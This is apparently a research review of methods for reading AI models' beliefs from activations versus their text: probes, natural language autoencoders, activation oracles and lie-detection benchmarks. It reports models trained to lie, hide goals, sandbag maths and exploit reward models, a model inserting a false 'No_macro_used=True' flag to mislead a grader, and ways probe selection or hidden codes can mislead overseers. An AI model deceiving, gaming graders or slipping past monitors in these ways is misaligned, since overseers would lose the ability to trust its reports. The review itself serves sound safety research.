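If the training data includes only situations like the first two, both reporters have the same loss. If it also includes a few faked videos, the human simulator has the lower loss. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get ten wrong because the video fooled them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990, and its correct answers on the other ten count as errors.

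Giving people all the data an AI receives may not be enough, because their labels can reflect only what they are able to work out from it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its owner all the data from its camera and laser scanner. The owner can't make sense of the laser data, so the drone may still have a much more accurate picture of the shapes around it than the owner does.

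For most networks, a linear probe is probably too simple to simulate a person watching a video. But a language model may already do most of that simulation itself. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing what various groups of people believe helps a model to predict what they write. A linear probe would then only need to find the direction for "people like the labeller would believe this". Researchers also have no settled way of finding out what a model knows, as opposed to what they think it knows, so they can't label examples of its knowledge.

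This is a serious problem for premise 4 under the definition of selection to persuade, because the probe would have learned to give different verdicts if the labellers had believed different things. Its verdicts will match what people would have concluded anyway, so it will seem trustworthy but fail in the cases where they most need it. If the AI then chooses its actions based on the reporter's answers, it will again favour actions that fool people.

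### Selection that other readers can undo

The third reply shows that premise 4 is false as a general claim. Reading activations involves selection, and the results from random networks show that this selection can produce convincing nonsense. But it differs from the selection that shapes written explanations, because it happens after the model has computed its activations and leaves them unchanged.

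When training has shaped an explanation to please raters, every reader sees the same slanted text. But if a researcher picks the layer of a 40-layer model that best fits her expectations, a colleague can still examine the other 39. Her errors also differ from other researchers' errors, because they come from her choices and not from the model. Someone who expects the model to be honest is likely to stop at a probe that supports that view, while someone who suspects deception will stop at a different one. When they compare results, they will see that they disagree and realize there is a problem.

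Researchers can prevent many of these errors by preregistering, which means writing down the concept, examples, layer and other choices before seeing any results. A researcher who prefers to explore first can instead choose her best layer and then test that layer alone on new data. This reduces the chance of a false result from 87% to about 4% in the example with 40 independent layers and nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report their choices and test them against random networks, but exempts exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses. It concedes that a researcher could still set up the analysis to favour the explanation she likes, but her readers would be able to see that she had done so.

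Independent probes help most when they differ in their data and assumptions as well as their method. Farquhar and colleagues found that consistency search agreed more often than chance would explain with a simpler method that ignores consistency. Both methods also followed Alice, so their agreement would not have been evidence that either had found the truth. Disagreement can be ambiguous too. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network makes two copies of its input, and either copy is enough to produce the output. One team might trace the output to the first copy and another to the second, and each account would fit what the network normally does.

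The human simulator would pass all of these checks. It could succeed on a preregistered test, do much better on real labels than on a control task, and beat every random network. It would also agree with any other probe trained on the same people's judgements. To detect it, researchers need cases where people were confidently wrong and someone later found the right answer, such as a theft that only a second, hidden camera recorded. Even then, the model might make the same mistake as people, or its truth direction might change with the conversation.

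### When a reading is meant to persuade someone else

So far, the person choosing the probe has also drawn the conclusion, and has had good reason to want the truth. A developer who wants permission to release a model chooses probes to produce readings for a regulator or the public, and may prefer readings that favor release.

Suppose a developer has a deceptive model and 20 probes, each of which catches 90% of deceptive models, with independent errors. The chance that at least one probe misses the deception is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the developer publishes only that probe's result, a regulator who knows its accuracy will think a deceptive model had only a 10% chance of passing. Real probes tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the 88%. But the developer could also adjust the thresholds and training examples until some probe gives a reassuring result.

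This fully counts as selection to persuade, because the developer would publish different readings if the regulator found different evidence reassuring. The model plays no part in the selection, and its activations may contain clear signs of deception that the regulator never hears about.

Selection can also happen without dishonesty. Engineers who get an alarming result will look for a bug in the probe, and they may well find one. If they accept reassuring results without a similar check, their published results will make the model look better than it is, even if each decision was reasonable.

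Preregistration helps here only if someone outside the company holds the plan and receives all the results. With all 20 probe results, the regulator could easily tell that the model was deceptive. About 18 of the probes would flag it, while only about two would flag an honest model if each had a 10% false-alarm rate.

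## When activations are translated into sentences

A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can instead use a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. But then she is reading text that a model wrote, which is what she was supposed to avoid by studying activations. Whether the selection that shapes an AI's written explanations also shapes these descriptions depends on what the verbalizer's training rewards.

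### A round trip through English

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more restricted form. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a version built at Anthropic in which the restricted form is English prose. It uses three copies of one language model:

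- The target is the model under study. Its weights stay fixed while it processes some text, and the researchers record an activation *h* at one layer.
- The verbalizer receives *h* in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description *z*.
- The reconstructor reads *z* without seeing *h*, and produces a guess *ĥ* at the original activation.

Training tries to reduce the average of

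loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which means subtracting one list from the other entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and the guess is (0.8, 0.6), the loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller loss.

Nobody rates the descriptions, and nothing in the loss requires them to be readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text leading up to each activation, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the activations. The verbalizer first learned to write these summaries, and the reconstructor learned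 to turn them into activations. Both then went through reinforcement learning, where a penalty kept the verbalizer from straying too far from this way of writing.

The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average loss / average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the reconstructor has removed a fraction of 0.7 of the loss. Learning from Claude's summaries brought this fraction to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour, though some of the gains were small.

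### What the descriptions suggested

One example comes from a training transcript of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions ruled out macros, which are short scripts that automate a series of steps. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the flag as a way to mislead it. Anyone who read the script could have seen that the flag was false, but the motive that the descriptions seemed to add is much harder to check.

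Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar reasoning in a simpler case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, while a change in a random direction had less effect.

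So the description had captured something that influenced the choice. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the result doesn't show whether this was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency toward one kind of output. The behaviour was also fragile, and the experiment apparently can't be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

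The same editing method worked about half the time on a poem. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words and steered the model with the difference, it often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", sometimes in odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

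Other checks didn't depend on the reconstructor. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs also showed this, since features for "ends with 91" were already active as the model read the problem. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

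In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful, because the faulty examples existed whether or not the descriptions captured the model's thinking accurately.

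### Awareness of being tested

Developers rely on safety tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, so they want to know when it recognises a test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. It chose not to, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

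To measure this more widely, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that they flagged transcripts for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

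These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens, just as testing more layers produces more false hits. If something has an independent 0.5% chance of appearing in each description, it has a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 50 descriptions. The percentages are useful for comparing sets of transcripts, but they don't measure how strongly a model believes anything.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed three things that ought to affect it:

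- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test.
- They added a vector to the model's activations, calculated from the difference between a prompt saying that a test was under way and a similar prompt that didn't. On all six tests they tried, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share.
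- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The share fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that it needn't be a belief about being tested, because a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to all three changes in the same way. The steering experiment partly answers this objection, since its vector came from prompts that explicitly mentioned testing. But those prompts may also have activated a representation of artificial prompts, so the vector could contain both that and a representation of testing.

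### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

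The reward helps explain these errors. Suppose a passage is about a Korean king, and its activation is (0.6, 0.8). A description that says only "Korean history" might lead to a guess of (0.8, 0.6), with a loss of 0.08. Naming the right king might give a perfect reconstruction. Naming the wrong king from the same dynasty might give (0.71, 0.71), with a loss of about 0.02. The wrong name gets a higher reward than no name because it brings the guess closer to the activation. When the researchers deleted claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most. Removing false claims related to the passage still did more damage than removing unrelated false claims.

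Šekrst and Geld see this as a general flaw in judging descriptions by reconstruction, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Their example description makes two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the activation, the second claim could be false without lowering the reward.

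Two tests of publicly released verbalizers support this. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The verbalizer's description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something the conversation didn't contain, the original won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), so the reconstructor may have done little better than guessing. The test treats the original description as true, though, and some of its claims may also have been false.

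In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. The test is insensitive, so the real share is probably higher. Much of the detail also seems to be missing from the activation, which would mean the verbalizer made it up.

It isn't clear whether more training makes this worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed flat. The input text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims from four verbalizers that Anthropic released. But a separate language model, given only a description, picked the passage's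 real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore contain a lot of information even when most of its individual claims are wrong or unsupported.

Lek and colleagues propose rewarding a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations it could apply to, instead of a single best guess. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims, but it still doesn't reward the verbalizer for making true claims.

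### Hidden codes

A verbalizer and its reconstructor might also develop a code that people can't read, so that an innocent-looking description carries information its words don't express. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow with training. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword descriptions and found similarly little effect.

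Dingeto did find codes in small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. Most of this dependence disappeared when Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained reconstructor, while the dependence on true statements remained. The false statements had apparently acquired a private meaning during the original pair's training.

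These findings are compatible. Paraphrasing can expose a code that depends on the choice or order of words, but it leaves false statements in place. If "the king is Jungjong" had come to stand for something else, it could still do so after translation into French. Another of Anthropic's edits removed contradictory statements, which made reconstruction much worse. The researchers reasonably attributed this to lost information, but a code made of false statements would produce the same result. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor, as Dingeto did, would be a better test of the large verbalizers.

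### Verbalizers that answer questions

Other verbalizers learn from questions with known answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on about a million examples. These were questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes/no questions such as whether a statement was true, and questions about which words came just before or after the activation. Users can ask the resulting "oracle" any question about an activation.

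They tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It had never learned to express uncertainty, so it usually gave an answer, often a wrong one.

A question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from their verbalizers, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. They give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted than to an oracle's "yes" when someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian. But a description may never mention what the auditor wants to know.

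With either kind of verbalizer, it can be hard to tell whether the text reflects the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. A model that saw only the input text did as well as verbalizers that read the activations. Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people. A question-answering verbalizer got the person's country right 72% of the time when the biographies matched what one might guess from the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people.

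They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target on made-up biographies. The verbalizer then named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time, with at most ten foods to choose from. The target had never learned these facts, so the verbalizer was drawing on its own training.

Broader training seems to help. On a similar test with shuffled details, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles scored about 14% on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They must have read some of the details from the activations.

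The same question affects Anthropic's most ambitious test. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then looked for the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic, the auditor found the motive 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even though it had no access to the data that taught the model this motive. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had the hidden knowledge in its own weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the motive could be read from the activations.

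### What each verbalizer is selected for

Training with the reconstruction loss would have produced the same descriptions even if Anthropic's auditors had different ideas about what makes a model look honest, so by the definition used here the descriptions are not selected to persuade the auditors. Training rewards a description that flatters the target only if it helps to rebuild the activation. This is an advantage over explanations that raters score.

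The descriptions are selected for their effect on a reader, the reconstructor. Training compares the reconstructed activations with the real ones, which favours information useful for reconstruction, but it doesn't test whether each statement is true. Dingeto showed that someone could exploit this by inserting lies into the descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the drop in score that the lies would otherwise have caused. A good score therefore doesn't protect against a verbalizer or person with an incentive to mislead.

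Human preferences also enter through Claude's summaries, which the researchers used as a starting point. This selected for text that people could read, which is different from text that makes a model look good, but the summaries also contain Claude's assumptions about what models think. Training on reconstruction doesn't reliably remove such assumptions. Lek and colleagues describe earlier work in which verbalizers with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but some gave more plausible descriptions than others. If Claude tends to suppose that a model in a strange scenario suspects a test, the verbalizer may write that the target suspects one even when it doesn't.

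Training selects activation oracles to match their labels. Many of these labels are hard to dispute, such as which words came next or what the model's instructions were. But an oracle trained on people's judgements of whether a model was being deceptive could learn to predict what people would conclude rather than whether the model was deceptive, like the human simulator in the diamond example.

Šekrst and Geld argue that natural language autoencoders share a problem with chains of thought, because in both cases training can reward fluent text about a model's reasoning without requiring it to be accurate. They are right about faithfulness, but a verbalizer's errors have a different source from those of a model trained to please raters. As with a badly chosen probe, another team can also go back to the activation and test the description with a different verbalizer or by steering the model.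 Anthropic recommends such checks, but Šekrst and Geld point out that these are hardest to carry out for hidden aims and strategic deception, where researchers have no known answer to compare the description with unless they planted the deception themselves.

The person reading the descriptions then has to choose which passages to believe. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would produce half a million tokens. That gives her far more to choose from than a set of probes does, and if she reads for themes, she also decides what counts as a theme. Anthropic's study of test awareness limited this freedom by using random tokens and an automatic grader, which agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. For comparison with real use, the study applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using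 the company's coding tool. The procedure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests. A single memorable passage, like the one about the macro flag, has no such comparison.

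## Which source reveals more in direct comparisons

If readers' reactions have slanted a model's text but not its activations, someone reading the activations should learn more about the model than someone reading the text, especially where the text is most slanted. Several groups have compared the two sources on the same models, mostly by trying to detect lies.

The outcome of these comparisons depends heavily on their setup. The person or program reading the text may see the model's chain of thought or only its final reply, and training may or may not have pushed that text to hide something. A statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, so researchers also need a way to establish what the model believes, and their method can favour one source over the other.

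### Disagreement without deception

Probes turned out to be slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some researchers took this to mean that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance* using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which had learned only to predict text, so no rater had shaped their answers. They compared the probe's output with the probability the model gave to each answer, looking for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They cautioned that even such cases wouldn't show that the model believed one thing and chose to say another.

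A probe of GPT-J's activations was right about 71.0% of a set of true and false claims, compared with 50.4% for the model's answers. The gap was smaller on science questions, where the probe scored 88.6% and the answers 84.1%. But most disagreements arose where either the probe or the model was uncertain. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%, and the probe gives the right one 55%. If we only count right and wrong answers, the probe seems to have found hidden knowledge, even though it barely favored the right answer. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were rare on two of the three sets of questions. They were more common on the third, where the probe also made more errors.

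The probes had also been trained on labelled examples, while the models had answered without such training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the sets and less accurate by 1.7 on the other. Much of the probe's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its training. Combining the answers with the probe was also more accurate than using the probe alone in four of six cases, so the answers contained information that the probes missed.

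### Thirteen models trained to lie

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger comparison. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's chain of thought and its reply, but not the instructions the model had received beforehand. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counted as a lie.
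- The "Apollo" probe, based on the 2025 study *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, averaged its scores over the words of the reply.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe read the activation at the point where the model answered yes or no to the question of whether it had just lied.
- The last detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions and looked for a pattern in the log-probabilities of its answers, which are the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

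The researchers first told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or with lies. To establish what a model believed, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to lie without being told to. Each had a secret, such as that it invented citations or deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. One kind of model had learned to believe the user was female. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. But when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

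The table gives the median results for the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
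|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models.

The two measures differ because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. If honest replies score 1 and 2 and lies score 3 and 4, the AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 5 would catch no lies and give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The Apollo probe's 0.52 therefore makes the activations look less informative than they were. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which worked badly on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the original Apollo study had set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

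Still, a fall in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75 is large, and outdated probes don't explain it, because the researchers fitted new ones to each trained model. They also tested ordinary models that were only prompted to keep the secret about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these models too, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for it to detect.

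### How the check on belief favours the judge

To use these models as a test, the researchers had to show that each one believed the opposite of what it said. They did this mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, and they discarded responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. The remaining lies were therefore ones a reader of the reasoning could catch.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge catches 95% of those 60 but only 10% of the other 40, for a total of 61. A probe catches 70% of both kinds, for a total of 70. If the researchers discard the 40 lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal, the judge's success rate rises to 95% and the probe's stays at 70%, so the judge looks much better even though it caught fewer of the original 100 lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in their summary of *Did you lie?* they describe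 the judge as "favoured almost by construction".

The researchers also looked for the beliefs in unfamiliar tasks, like the French translation. The models with a secret about gender acted on it 60% of the time in one version and 78% in a newer one. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs existed, but the researchers' selection of which lies to keep was still biased.

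Skipping the check on whether a model believes something other than what it says would have been worse. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The models might have been responding by reflex, a possibility Smith and colleagues had raised. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely confessed to things like hidden goals on 17–27% of questions even without special training. If a test labels such replies as lies, even a perfect detector will seem to fail. But proving that a model believes something else is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only the lies they have some way to detect.

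The researchers trained the models on examples in which the chain of thought openly discussed the secret and only the reply denied it, so the experiment also doesn't test reasoning that training has shaped to fool a reader. The judge could read text that training had pushed toward candour, and the argument for activations doesn't imply that a probe should beat the judge in that case. The result does count against the stronger view that activations are generally the better source. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

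### Monitors without the reasoning

In *Telling FIBS*, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, compared probes with monitors that couldn't see the chain of thought. It trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Usually the evidence for the model's belief was in the transcript itself, such as when a tool returned one result and the model reported another. In later tests, the researchers also inferred a belief if the model answered differently once they removed some pressure to lie, or if it couldn't have done well in training without the belief.

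The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing office work and system administration, some of which had instructions to secretly pursue a second task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They compared the probes with language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions and rated how suspicious each step was.

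The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on the two benchmarks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors. A small difference in AUROC can mask a larger one at useful thresholds, because AUROC covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor using Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. Commercial models might have been stronger monitors, but their providers blocked too many of the requests.

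It isn't clear that slanted text explains this result. The agents had been told to carry out the secret task, and the monitors saw neither those instructions nor the agents' reasoning. The probes could have outperformed the monitors because they had access to more information, which would have helped even if the visible text had been candid. Nobody had trained these agents against the monitors' verdicts, either. FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of artificial scenarios across many fields, to test how well such probes work elsewhere.

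A test with hidden goals comes closer to the prediction. Two models each denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, someone reading the denials could only guess which one. A probe on the models' activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is the clearest case in these studies of activations revealing what a misleading reply concealed.

The researchers used eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was above 90% on five of them, 81% and 83% on the two with a secret about gender, and 63% on the one that underperformed at maths. The probe probably did better than the Security Institute's probes because it had more varied training data and could combine many layers and tokens. Comparing AUROCs also avoids the problem of badly placed thresholds.

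But a much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. A lying model may answer "yes" and still give "no" a higher probability than an honest model would. These probabilities are part of the model's output, so one can sometimes detect a misleading reply without reading the middle layers.

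We can't use this test to judge whether a reader of the chain of thought would have done better. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't, so a similar monitor would have scored almost perfectly.

They explain the probe's failure on the maths model by arguing that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. They found that the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation may be right, and results from activation oracles gave it some support. But if researchers revise their view of what a model believes whenever a probe's result contradicts it, they will have trouble finding out when the probe is wrong.

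They also tested Chinese models on 90 politically sensitive questions, where the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes repeated official falsehoods. These answers are a more natural example of text that someone may have shaped for its effect on readers. All the probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled the answers just by reading them. A text monitor with the relevant historical knowledge therefore didn't need activations to catch the falsehoods, although one with the same blind spots as the censored models would have missed them.

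### When the reader can check the facts

EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest that tested how well lies can be detected from text alone. Nineteen teams built detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller language model as a judge. In the other, it could also use activations and output probabilities. To establish what each model believed, the organisers asked it the same thing several times without pressure to lie. They also trained some of the models to vary the style of their lies.

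The organisers' own text judge had an average AUROC of 0.758, while their three probes had 0.644, 0.632 and 0.565. The judge scored 0.96 on one test set and about 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reached 0.926 with a text-only detector and 0.945 with a second detector that could also look inside the model. Activations may have contributed little to even this small gain, because the second detector used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. Otherwise it added the model's own output probabilities to the text judge's score. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested got lies and honest replies the wrong way round on at least one unfamiliar set of examples.

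EleutherAI's judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then broke the reply into separate claims and checked each one. This works if the judge knows the facts, because then it doesn't matter how persuasive the reply is. EleutherAI warns that the method may fail against a model that knows more than its judge. Raters who can't check an answer are in the same position. The argument for activations matters most in such cases, but we can't learn much about them from this contest.

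Detectors that read text can also fail on unfamiliar lies, so poor transfer is not unique to detectors that read activations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got models to contradict answers they had given under neutral conditions, then trained them to say whether a transcript contained a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. About a quarter of the original labels changed when a second model reviewed them, so some of the apparent errors in all these studies may be errors in the labels.

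### What the reasoning leaves out

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has compared probes with monitors that could read the chain of thought. For *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), its researchers tested three leading open-weight models on programming and other agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. They derived a direction from activations on simple artificial examples of cheating in code. Ordinary web text about gaming a measure, including a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests, also activated this direction strongly.

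Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought missed. This is a reason to use both, but it doesn't show which catches more, since the monitors may also have caught cases that the probes missed. The claim that models "know" they are cheating depends on what the probe's direction represents. A model could represent the idea of gaming a test because the task resembles a test, without representing its own solution as cheating. We also don't know whether the models' developers had penalised incriminating reasoning, so the monitors might have missed cases because training kept the evidence out of the text or because the reasoning never mentioned the shortcut.

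Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, another study from 2026, avoids some of these difficulties by predicting a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. That answer is easy to check, though the study treats it as what the model believed. The researchers made predictions at various points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, using a probe that read the activations, a text monitor that read the reasoning so far, and a third method that interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.

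On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probe could often identify the answer almost from the start, while the text monitor needed much more of the text. In one case the probe was confident before the model had finished reading a history question, yet the model then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and considered each option several times. On harder science questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together.

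On easy questions, activations revealed the model's answer before its written reasoning did, but making the model answer immediately also revealed it early, and this method reads only text. The model hadn't stated its answer yet but would do so if interrupted. Goodfire says it isn't accusing the models of deception. Training for correct answers doesn't require a model to keep readers informed as it reasons, so a probe can beat a text monitor even if no reader's judgment has ever shaped the text.

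Training that directly targets the reasoning is a better test of the prediction. Singhal and Kumar tried this in *Believe it or Not*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that didn't mention them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. It never mentioned a hint, whereas the deployed models in earlier hint experiments sometimes did.

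To see what had changed inside the model, Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a network's computation using a long list of features, much as sparse autoencoders approximate its activations. The transcoders had been fitted to the original model, so places where they failed on the trained model indicated new computation. These failures were concentrated in layers 20–23. Two features that had never been active in the original model were also active in the trained model on every prompt tested.

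An auditor could therefore have seen that training had changed something, but not what it had taught the model to do. The part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth of the total, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in the format of the answers. Singhal and Kumar found that the pattern of change was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971), and they take this as proof of a general mechanism for concealment. That conclusion is too strong, because a change in format would also look the same in both conditions and could account for most of what they measured.

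In this case, comparing the model's answers with and without the hints gave much clearer evidence than either its reasoning or its activations. The fall from 98% to 38% shows that the model relied on the hints, and an auditor who suspected this could confirm it without looking inside the network.
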